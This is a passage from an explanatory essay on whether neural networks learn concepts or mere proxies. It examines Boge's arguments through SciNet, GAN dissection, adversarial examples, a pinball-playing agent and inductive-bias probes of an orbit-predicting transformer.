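Here m is the mass, κ is the spring constant, and b is the damping factor, which determines how fast the swings die down. The researchers varied b and κ between pendulums but kept the mass at 1 kilogram and used the same amplitude A₀ and starting phase δ₀ each time.

SciNet had three units between the encoder and the decoder. After training on 95,000 examples, it predicted positions with a typical error below 2% of the amplitude. One unit's activation depended almost linearly on damping, another's on the spring constant, and the third barely varied. SciNet had thus learned to encode each example in two numbers, although its training did not specify which quantities physicists use. However, the training penalised correlations between the units, which encourages a network to store independent quantities separately.

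SciNet satisfies the second step almost by design. The decoder doesn't receive the observations, so any information it uses about a particular pendulum must come through the three units. The label "spring constant" is less secure. The mass is fixed at 1 kilogram, so κ and κ/m are numerically equal, and a unit that tracks one also tracks the other. Damping is also so weak in these examples that it changes the frequency by at most about 2.5%, so the same unit could be tracking something close to frequency. Iten and colleagues describe the stored quantity as the frequency in one place and the spring constant in another. Using pendulums with different masses would separate κ from κ/m, but no network could recover κ from positions alone, because the motion depends on κ only through κ/m.

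### Why Boge denies both networks the concepts

Boge argues that the networks had no concepts of mass, rapidity, damping or the spring constant, although they behaved as if they did on the tasks their designers set. He argues that the collision classifier had no conception of particles scattering and decaying, so it could not link "mass" to "particle", "scatter" or "decay". It would have failed if moved to a task where those links mattered. He thinks SciNet's units also lacked the links that would make them concepts.

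Boge also expects meaningless links. Physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, and simulations contain artefacts, patterns produced by the program rather than the physics. If an artefact happened to vary with the mass, a network might rely on it. He concludes that the networks learned statistical correlations among numbers.

He imagined these altered tasks to illustrate how the test would work. His paper does not report testing the collision classifier or SciNet on them. Researchers have since tested other networks on altered physics tasks.

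His prediction about the classifier is probably correct, but its failure would be hard to interpret because its only output is a score for one kind of collision against another. That output could not express an answer about decay, whatever the classifier's features were linked to. A fairer test would keep the trained features, add a new output and briefly train the network on a task about decay. If it learned no faster than a network trained from scratch, that would be evidence that the links were missing.

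His expectation about artefacts needs a similar check. If an artefact varies with mass in every training example, nothing in the data shows that it should be ignored, and a physics student with the same data might rely on it too. Researchers would need to show that the network still relies on the artefact after receiving evidence that the artefact is irrelevant.

### Fallible human concepts

Because the definition requires only one failure outside T, and people fail at many tasks, it may seem to make every human concept a proxy. Freiesleben mentions a child who can add positive numbers but goes wrong when one of the numbers is negative. Whatever the child has learned plays all the roles of an adult's concept of addition on sums of positive numbers, but not on other sums.

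Whether this is a problem depends on what y stands for in the definition. For Boge, concepts are representations that explain how actual people and animals succeed, and sometimes how they fail. If y were instead an ideal concept that never led to a mistake, everybody would have only proxies. An adult's concept of addition trivially plays its own roles in every task, including those the adult gets wrong, so it is not a proxy for itself. A network's feature is a proxy only if it fails to do something that the human representation would have done. A mistake that most people also make is therefore no evidence that the network has a proxy.

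The child's representation still meets the definition of a proxy if the adult's concept is the standard. Boge could accept this, since he allows that some organisms may have only proxies, though the example he suggests is plants. But it would be odd to say that children who are halfway through learning arithmetic have no concept of addition. Freiesleben avoids this by treating concept learning as a matter of degree. Boge could also appeal to his requirement that concepts be revisable. A teacher can extend the child's addition to negative numbers while the child keeps what they already know. On this reading, a failed task is much weaker evidence that a system has only a proxy if the system can learn to pass the task by building on what it already has.

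### Does a single objective rule out new links?

Boge doubts that networks can extend their representations in this way, because their training has a single objective. He doesn't think it matters that a loss function may contain several terms, such as one for accuracy and one that keeps the weights small.

The general-purpose models of 2026 fit this premise poorly. Developers typically train them first to predict text and then for other goals, such as following instructions and solving problems. Many also process images. Even training on prediction alone may produce a good deal of structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict text develop representations that combine the definition-like structure of human concepts with their graded boundaries.

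Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed familiar, unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid. They then gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, a long sequence of words produced by wandering from each word to one of its neighbours. The model had to continue the sequence with a valid neighbour. Its weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned about the grid could only come from the sequence.

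To follow what happened inside, they averaged the model's internal state for each word and calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar states. As the sequence grew, the energy fell, and plots of the states came to resemble the grid. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model's predictions improved rapidly. Copying neighbours the model had already seen could not explain the pattern of improvement.

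Park and colleagues also placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The ordinary weekly cycle remained the strongest pattern in the model's states, with the new ring as a weaker pattern alongside it. Given enough text, the model still followed the new order. The old links survived while new ones formed between words that already had meanings. This is roughly what Boge requires with the phrase "stable but revisable," and training on a single objective evidently does not prevent it.

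A new link also has to be usable. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grid experiment with four open-weight models and then changed the task. After the wandering sequence, the models were given a few examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two steps below it, and asked to match a new word. They answered correctly about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid and also struggled on the other arrangements.

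Their control addresses the kind of confusion that Yetman's map example illustrates. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75% on the same grid, so difficulty with the rule was only part of the problem. The models had formed a map of the grid but often could not use it for a new purpose. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. Advanced models that write out long chains of reasoning sometimes succeeded, but not reliably.

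Later work suggests that this limit isn't fixed. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adapts the same task, using fruit names and two-step moves, and reports that a few worked examples can lead models to use the map. Together, the experiments partly support Boge's conclusion about plasticity, but for a different reason from the one he gave. Models trained largely on prediction can form new links after training, but they have trouble using those links when the task changes. How much trouble they have depends on the model and the prompt.

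These experiments all use arbitrary arrangements of words, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can enrich a concept such as "epigenetics" over a long course of study. Boge thinks several kinds of input would strengthen the case that a network has concepts. One reason to agree is that such a network can connect the word "dog" with the look of a dog as well as with other words. But images alone might not supply the sensorimotor representations or the cognitive map of space that, as Shea notes, language models seem to lack. A second kind of input also doesn't guarantee the right links, since a network can learn one proxy from pictures and another from text and connect the two.

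### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to count and do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but it was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use its name for networks that succeed by relying on something that won't be there in other situations. Boge describes a network that achieved superhuman scores in a pinball video game without using the flippers. It moved the ball near a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering the switch. A real pinball machine would have detected the movement and ended the turn.

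Boge is at least as interested in the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, where a proxy succeeds and every human concept fails. In his notation, T may be part of a larger set of tasks, T*, that includes some task outside T at which the network succeeds through its proxy but no person can succeed with the concepts they have. A proxy therefore differs from a concept but is not necessarily worse.

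The problem arises when a network relies on a pattern that holds across large, complicated datasets and is very useful for prediction, but that people cannot easily recognise. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without the concepts to understand them. Boge uses AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to illustrate how prediction can outpace understanding. In a 2020 contest, it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in about two-thirds of the test cases. He quotes a staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction but had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. The example shows a gap between prediction and understanding, but it does not show that AlphaFold2 uses a pattern for which people have no concept.

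Another experiment with SciNet shows why such a pattern would be hard to identify. Iten and colleagues gave the network the positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and required its stored numbers to change by a constant amount at each step. It learned to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The researchers could recognise this because they already knew from Copernicus which angles to plot against the units. With data from a poorly understood part of physics, researchers might not know what to plot.

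Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies, because a system with concepts could explain its discovery to people, whereas explanations from a system without them would probably often be nonsense. He was writing about the language models of 2022. Models that reason in words have since become far more capable, and researchers can at least question them about their answers. The concern still applies in full to a network like SciNet, which outputs only numbers.

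In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) offer part of a remedy. They argue that methods for explaining AI systems can contribute to science when researchers build them into the research process, and that the explanations should be testable. For instance, if a method indicates that a network detects a certain structure in a tissue sample, scientists can examine the tissue for it. Boge and Mosig have this kind of check in mind for the life sciences, the source of their case studies.

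The test for proxies has no such remedy, because its third step requires a list of the links the concept should have, and nobody can write that list for a concept no human has yet formed. Researchers could still find the feature and show that the network depends on it. But if the network then gave a surprising answer on an altered task, they would have to check the answer against the world to learn whether it was wrong or was something people hadn't known.

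## What do links to meaningless patterns show?

The second sign of a proxy is a link to a meaningless pattern. Researchers can look for this sign without a list of the links the concept should have, but they still have to decide which changes to the input shouldn't matter. Much of the dispute over this sign is about that decision.

### Faulty units in an image generator

Boge takes his first example from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns random numbers into a picture and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from photographs. Each improves by training against the other. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined generators that produce pictures of churches, bedrooms, dining rooms and other scenes. They labelled the units by network dissection, as in the scene network. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables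 with an overlap score of 34%, although the tables differed in colour, material and shape. It was one of 31 units in a 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

To find out whether such units cause the objects, the researchers forced a set of units to zero in one copy of a picture and to a high value in another. They defined the average causal effect of the units on a class of object c, such as trees, as

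δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c marks the pixels that show c, x_on and x_off are the two copies, and E is the average over many pictures and positions. Zeroing more of the tree units removed more of the trees from pictures of churches, while the buildings remained.

In a generator of conference rooms, zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generators had learned which objects are essential to a scene, since a conference room needs chairs and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

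Other units produced flaws in the generated pictures. For each unit, the researchers looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most strongly. Within about ten minutes, they had found 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws, which Boge describes as typically vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges. Zeroing these units removed the flaws and left the rest of each picture the same. It also reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons.

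### From smudges to the absence of concepts

Boge argues from these flaws to a conclusion about the whole generator. His argument has five premises:

1. Some of the generator's units add smudges to bedrooms, just as others add beds.
2. Beds don't typically come with smudges, so a person thinking about bedrooms would probably never learn a semantic link between the two.
3. Smudges too faint for people to see might still occur regularly with beds in the training photographs, and the generator could have learned this correlation between pixels.
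4. If smudges are as meaningful to the generator as beds, it is doubtful that anything is meaningful to it.
5. Any minimal semantic net in the generator would have to link beds to meaningless blobs and treat the blobs as a kind of object. Learned correlations between groups of pixels explain the generator's behaviour equally well without such a net.

He concludes that the generator has no semantic net and therefore no concept of a bed, but he doesn't deny that it has a proxy. On prompts that never activated the smudge units, it would have produced bedrooms without trouble. If the task were to pass its pictures off as photographs, the smudges could reveal that they were generated.

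The experiments give the fourth premise little support. A generator can have some units for beds and others for smudges without the two being linked. If they were linked, removing the smudge units should have affected the beds, but the flawless parts of the pictures stayed the same. A direct test would be to force the bed units on and off and check whether the smudges appear and disappear with them, but Bau and colleagues do not report one. Boge also points out that they repaired the generator by removing units, not by training it further, but such a clean repair suggests that the fault was local.

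Smudges may also come from flaws in how the generator produces images. Training pushes the generator to make images that the discriminator classifies as real, so a smudge that the discriminator doesn't detect goes uncorrected. The generator could therefore have a concept of a bed and still produce beds with smudges on them, just as someone who knows what a bed is may leave blots when drawing one with a leaky pen.

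The church generator's tendency to put doors on buildings is a sensible link. Bau and colleagues traced it into the later layers, where the door units had less effect near trees or sky. Boge could say that this, too, is only a correlation between pixels. But if that explanation covers both sensible and meaningless links, the smudges give it no extra support.

### The panda and other adversarial examples

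Boge's second kind of evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Buckner (2021) reports in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that, in the best-known example, a classifier labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The added noise looks random, but the attacker computes it from the network itself:

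x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the network's error on the correct label, and ∇ₓL measures how each pixel affects that error. Every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the error. Engineers can defend a network by adversarial training, which adds the altered pictures to the training set with their correct labels.

Boge relies on research that found two limits to this defence. The first is that it can fail against an "unforeseen attack", which uses a method the network wasn't trained on. For example, simulated snow or fog can cause severe errors in a network trained to resist computed noise. Heavier snow hides more of the object from a person, but it isn't generally more likely to cause an error in the network.

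The second limit is the "blind spot". To find one, researchers take a test picture and measure its average distance from the k most similar training pictures, using the activations in a hidden layer:

d(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

A picture in a blind spot is far from the training data by this measure, but people recognise it easily and the network still labels it correctly. Slightly shifting and rescaling its pixel values is enough to create an adversarial example, even if the network has had adversarial training.

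Boge's explanation is that training correlates hidden units' activations with distinctive pixel patterns, which people happen to recognise as pandas or gibbons. If a picture's pattern is only weakly correlated with the activations, a change people hardly notice can remove the correlation entirely. He thinks this is evidence that the network lacks meaningful representations, and that it is more direct than the evidence from the smudges, though perhaps weaker.

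Boge offers two comparisons. In one, a convict on the run gets past a police officer by wearing a little make-up, because the officer has never seen him in real life. We might wonder whether the officer had suddenly developed Alzheimer's disease, but nobody would blame alien concepts. In the other, the parrot Alex, who has seen only perfect circles as round shapes, recognises a yellow ellipse as round but not a slightly more elongated one in a darker yellow. Boge thinks we should conclude that Alex had only grouped certain stimuli together and had no concept of roundness.

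The police officer is a poor comparison, because people who fail to see through a disguise usually keep their concept of the person they are looking for. The attacker also calculates the noise from the network's own weights, an advantage the convict lacks. The ellipse is a better comparison, but it changes both shape and colour. Elongation affects how round something is, so a mistake caused by elongation might only mean that Alex draws the boundary in a different place. Colour has nothing to do with roundness, so if the darker yellow alone made him fail, that would be a meaningless link and would violate the requirement that shapes and colours combine freely.

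### Fragile patterns that predict

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, questioned whether the patterns behind adversarial examples are meaningless at all. By "features" they mean patterns in the data. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a pattern f gives each picture x a number f(x). It is useful if it correlates with the right label, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker can make to each picture:

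E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A pattern can be useful without being robust. To find out whether networks learn such fragile patterns, the researchers altered the photographs in a standard training set. For example, they would add faint noise to a picture of a dog until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, then store it with the label "cat". To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

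| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The visible objects are almost useless for learning the labels in the second row and misleading in the third, where every dog might be labeled "cat". So the new network must have learned from the fragile patterns, and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the right class. A critic found that a small part of the accuracy in the second row could come from robust patterns that leaked through. Such leakage can't explain the accuracy in the third row, because relying on robust patterns there would lead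 to wrong answers.

The finding also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures. Attacks made against the original network more often fooled the types that learned more from these pictures.

A pattern can be both informative and fragile. Suppose two classes have averages μ and −μ, and Σ describes how the measurements x vary within each class. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Suppose also that there are two independent measurements. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, but the classifier gives the second ten times the weight. An attacker can reverse the second's typical contribution by changing it by 0.2, while the first would need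 a change of 2. The classifier makes the best use of the data, but it is vulnerable because it judges the size of a change relative to how much that measurement varies, and people judge size differently.

In another experiment, the researchers built pictures that kept mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks considerably better. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that networks were also less accurate on natural photographs without the fragile patterns.

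Boge accepts the finding that fragile patterns can be widespread and useful, and draws on it to argue that networks might use patterns that people have no concept for. But this weakens his panda example, because a pattern that reliably predicts pandas in new photographs has some connection with pandas, even if no person would notice it.

A predictive pattern may be inherent in the subject, or it may be an artefact of how people collected or processed the pictures. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues cannot separate the two, because the training and test photographs came from the same collections. Testing on photographs from different cameras and sources would help, since an artefact of one collection should stop being predictive in the others.

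### Alien concepts

If the patterns are real, a network that relies on them may have concepts that people lack. Freiesleben speculates that, purely for prediction, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than concepts that they do. On this view, a link between "panda" and a faint texture seems meaningless to us only because we lack the concept behind it.

Boge considers the same reply for the image generator, that it might have a concept of greyish-violet smudges, but he thinks this stretches the word "concept" too far. Theories of concepts identify them by their meanings and their connections with other meaningful representations. We also attribute concepts because they explain something, but learned correlations already explain the smudges. His argument about adversarial examples relies on their fragility, which his story about the police officer illustrates.

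His answer doesn't rule out alien concepts, because a system could acquire a concept by learning correlations. But people who believe in them would have to show more than predictive success. They would have to show that the network can recombine the supposed concept with others or draw inferences from it, as they would for a familiar concept. Ilyas and colleagues tested only classification.

Freiesleben himself sees a different fault in adversarial examples. Even if a classifier finds a panda's altered texture very similar to a gibbon's, it should give more weight to the animal's shape. Networks also treat predictors as causes. People with more pets may be more likely to repay loans, but getting another pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. A network could make either mistake even if every pattern it used was related to the subject, because the mistakes concern how much weight a pattern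 should have and what it can explain.

### Whether people can guess the network's labels

The patterns may be less alien to people than they seem. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled some strange pictures, and asked them to guess its answers. The first of their eight experiments used 48 patterns that a computer program had produced to fool a classifier, such as a golden blob that the classifier labelled "bagel". For each pattern, participants chose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from the other pictures. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

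To test whether participants were only matching colours, a second experiment offered the classifier's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Participants preferred the first choice for 71% of the pictures. When another group could see all 48 labels at once, the classifier's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, against 10.4% by chance. Participants did better than chance even with pictures that resembled television static.

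Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. The classifier can only choose the best available label. Buckner warns against unfair comparisons, and uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Some studies, for example, tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers. A classifier with a fixed list of labels may be at a similar disadvantage, and the labels it gives adversarial examples may even be correct.

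Boge replies that these experiments cover only selected adversarial examples that still partly match what people can recognise, and that they don't explain unforeseen attacks or blind spots. Later evidence strengthens his reply. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports a reanalysis and five new experiments in which agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between pictures. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial properties such as colour. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures, labels and methods of attack, agreement fell to near chance.

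Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than concepts, since some of the changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Similarly, Buckner suggests that networks may fail because their acuity is too high, since rotating or smoothing a picture often defeats this kind of attack. Neither explanation works for simulated snow and fog, because people can see both clearly and still recognise the object behind them. Networks' failures on those pictures are therefore better evidence for Boge than the panda.

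### A pinball strategy that depends on the simulator

The pinball network that scores by nudging the table has a link that works only in the simulated game. As Boge recounts, Lapuschkin and colleagues investigated it in 2019 with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output and passes relevance backwards through the layers:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If unit i supplies 30% of the input to a single unit with a relevance of 2, it receives a relevance of 0.6. Repeating this calculation back to the pixels produces a map of the parts of the screen that influenced the decision. The flippers did not show up on the map. The researchers needed further analysis to discover the nudging, because a map shows which pixels are relevant but not what strategy the network used them for.

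Boge says that the network acquired a faulty proxy for pinball, one in which pinball is mostly a "nudging game". But nudging does produce points in the software, and he grants that human players might exploit it too. The link between nudging and points is useless only on a physical machine, which the network never encountered in training. The network's success therefore shows a difference between the simulator and real pinball, and is little evidence about whether the network could have learned the real game.

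Training data can also create such links in scientific work. Physicists who simulate a hypothetical particle have to assume a mass for it, and a classifier trained on the simulations may fail to recognise the particle if its actual mass is different. They can reduce the problem by penalising correlations between the classifier's output and the mass during training. In the image generators, Bau and colleagues found a living-room unit that responds to white strips at the top and bottom of a picture. The strips presumably came from the training photographs, so the unit had learned a real pattern in the collection that is unrelated to living rooms.

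### Feature, network or training data

Researchers still disagree about how much of adversarial vulnerability comes from the data. *Ignition Phase* (2025) attributes the vulnerability mainly to reliance on fragile patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that fragile patterns explain only some adversarial examples, and that others are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged such cases. Another researcher had built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures.

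Researchers can try to find the source of a meaningless link by training several networks of different types on the same data and applying the same alteration to each. If the alteration causes the same error in most of them, the pattern is probably in the data, but if only one network makes the error, the fault is probably in that network's weights.

Neither result would justify Boge's broader conclusion that nothing is meaningful to the network. That conclusion would require finding meaningless links from many of the network's features, on many tasks, and showing that these links affect how the network uses the features. The smudges provide much less evidence than this, because removing 20 units eliminated them.

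A claim about one feature needs evidence from inside the network, and Boge concedes that adversarial examples do not reliably identify which features a network uses. In the panda picture, the noise may have silenced units that respond to pandas. Or the noise may have left those units active and excited others that respond to gibbons, which would fit Freiesleben's complaint that networks give patterns the wrong weight. The panda feature itself is sensitive to the noise only in the first case. Researchers could test which happened by recording the activations before and after adding the noise, then restoring the panda units to their original values and checking whether the label changes back.

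## Can a network use what it learned when it is taught a new task?

A network that scores particle collisions needs a new output and a little more training before it can be used for questions about decay. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this kind of retraining into a general test. They teach a trained network a new task from a few examples, then check its predictions on cases they left out. Many rules fit the few examples, so the predictions show which kind of rule the network tends to learn, a tendency called its inductive bias.

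The main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Newton explained those patterns with forces and masses, and his laws also solved problems unrelated to orbits. A network that had learned Newton's laws while predicting orbits should need only a few examples to learn another Newtonian quantity, such as force. A network that had learned only a proxy for those laws would extrapolate from the examples differently.

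The no-free-lunch theorem explains why a few examples are enough to show a difference. If every rule were equally likely, all learning methods would do equally well on average. A method that learns quickly must therefore favour some rules, and researchers can check whether those are the rules they expect.

### The inductive bias probe

Researchers first choose a world model, a set of underlying states and a mapping φ from inputs to states. Suppose an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. The input is its list of moves, and the state is its final position. "Right" and "right, right, left" are different inputs that lead to the same state. If an output depends only on the state, it must be the same for both.

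The probe then has five steps:

1. Assign each state an output of 0 or 1 at random, and use these outputs to label 100 inputs.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on the 100 examples, which means continuing its training on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for a separate set of inputs.
4. Repeat the first three steps with new random outputs until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

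The researchers don't mark individual predictions right or wrong, because the examples may leave out some states, and the world model allows either output for a state the network has not seen. But the world model never allows two different outputs for the same state.

Vafa and colleagues use two measures. R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

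R-IB = E[1(m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ)) | φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ)]

m(x) is a copy's prediction for input x, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. E is the average over copies and pairs of inputs. R-IB uses only pairs in the same state, and D-IB uses only pairs in different states.

Take four inputs, with a and b in one state and c and d in another, and two fine-tuned copies:

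| | a | b | c | d | Matches among same-state pairs | Matches among different-state pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Second copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

Three of the four same-state comparisons match, so R-IB is 0.75. Two of the eight different-state comparisons match, so D-IB is 1 − 0.25, which is also 0.75.

These raw values are on different scales. A perfect learner would have a raw R-IB of 1, but its raw D-IB would average about 0.5, because random labelling gives two states the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures before reporting them. In their results, 1 means perfect performance and 0 means the network is uninformative. They reverse these meanings in one sentence of their appendix, but they also write there that large values indicate a stronger bias towards the state, which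 agrees with the results. They give no formula for the rescaling, so the two values of 0.75 can't be compared with the figures they report.

A network needs to do well on both measures. If it gave every input the same output, it would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish between states. If it answered every input at random, its answers for different states would match half the time, as a perfect learner's would, so it would have an excellent D-IB but a very poor R-IB.

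Exact matches are rare when outputs are continuous, so for orbits Vafa and colleagues measure how far apart the predictions for two inputs are across the fine-tuned copies. They compare this with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true states. If the network extrapolates from the same states as the oracle, it should make similar predictions for two inputs whenever the oracle does.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

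Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, the unit that a language model normally uses for a word or part of a word. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to predict the next token. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the training set had 20 billion tokens.

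The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and a perfect score is 1. Even 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

The researchers then ran the probe with outputs that were linear functions of the Newtonian state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The fine-tuned copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

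Force was a more direct test. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They made the task fairly easy. The training data included two force values from each test system, so within a system only the distance changed, and they tested only states similar to those in the training data. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the predictions:

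| Sample | Formula for the network's force predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

For comparison, an oracle received the true state and predicted the force from the two most similar states in the training data. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the training data and the search method were good enough to find the law. Unlike the network, though, the oracle didn't have to work out the state from a series of positions.

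The experiment shows that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it is weak evidence that they followed five other laws, though Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula for sample 2 is practically a constant, about 0.54. In samples 3 and 4, dividing by such a small mass gives a number so large that a slight change in mass can move the sine through its whole range.

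The researchers repeated the work with pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range. The probe results were still poor, and the fitted formula was F ∝ m₁ · e^(−r). This is also wrong, but it correctly has the force increase with one of the masses and decrease with distance.

They also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's coordinates and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and far more capable models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about current models.

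### Coordinates without a map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant bins, so the network had to learn from the orbits which bins were close together.

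Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, looking for the directions in its embeddings that best matched the true x and y coordinates. The R² was about 0.86 for each. When they plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that a network that represents position this poorly cannot reliably recover distances, and so cannot recover a force that depends on distance.

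However, this measurement covers only the embeddings, where the network's computation starts. The network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers probably corrected much of the distortion.

Smaller experiments with points on sine waves showed how the map depends on the encoding. With D training tokens and V bins, the results fitted

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

According to this formula, a map with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to be equally good. More data helped less at larger scales, so reducing the number of bins was the most effective improvement.

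Researchers can also avoid the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because errors accumulate when a network generates an orbit step by step, as each slightly wrong position becomes part of the input for the next. Bins limit these errors by rounding each position to one of a fixed set of values. Without bins, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space.

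Their solution was to add noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

L = Σᵢ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, f is the network, each ε is random noise and σ sets its size. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong positions. A moderate noise level, σ = 0.1, gave the most accurate orbits. After the researchers tuned both methods, ordinary numbers worked better than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

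### Ellipses or forces

Better coordinates did not by themselves lead the network to Newton's law. Liu and colleagues suspected that it was also seeing too much of the past. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where a(t) is the acceleration caused by gravity at the current position. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. Kepler's approach is to fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, for which a long series of positions is more useful.

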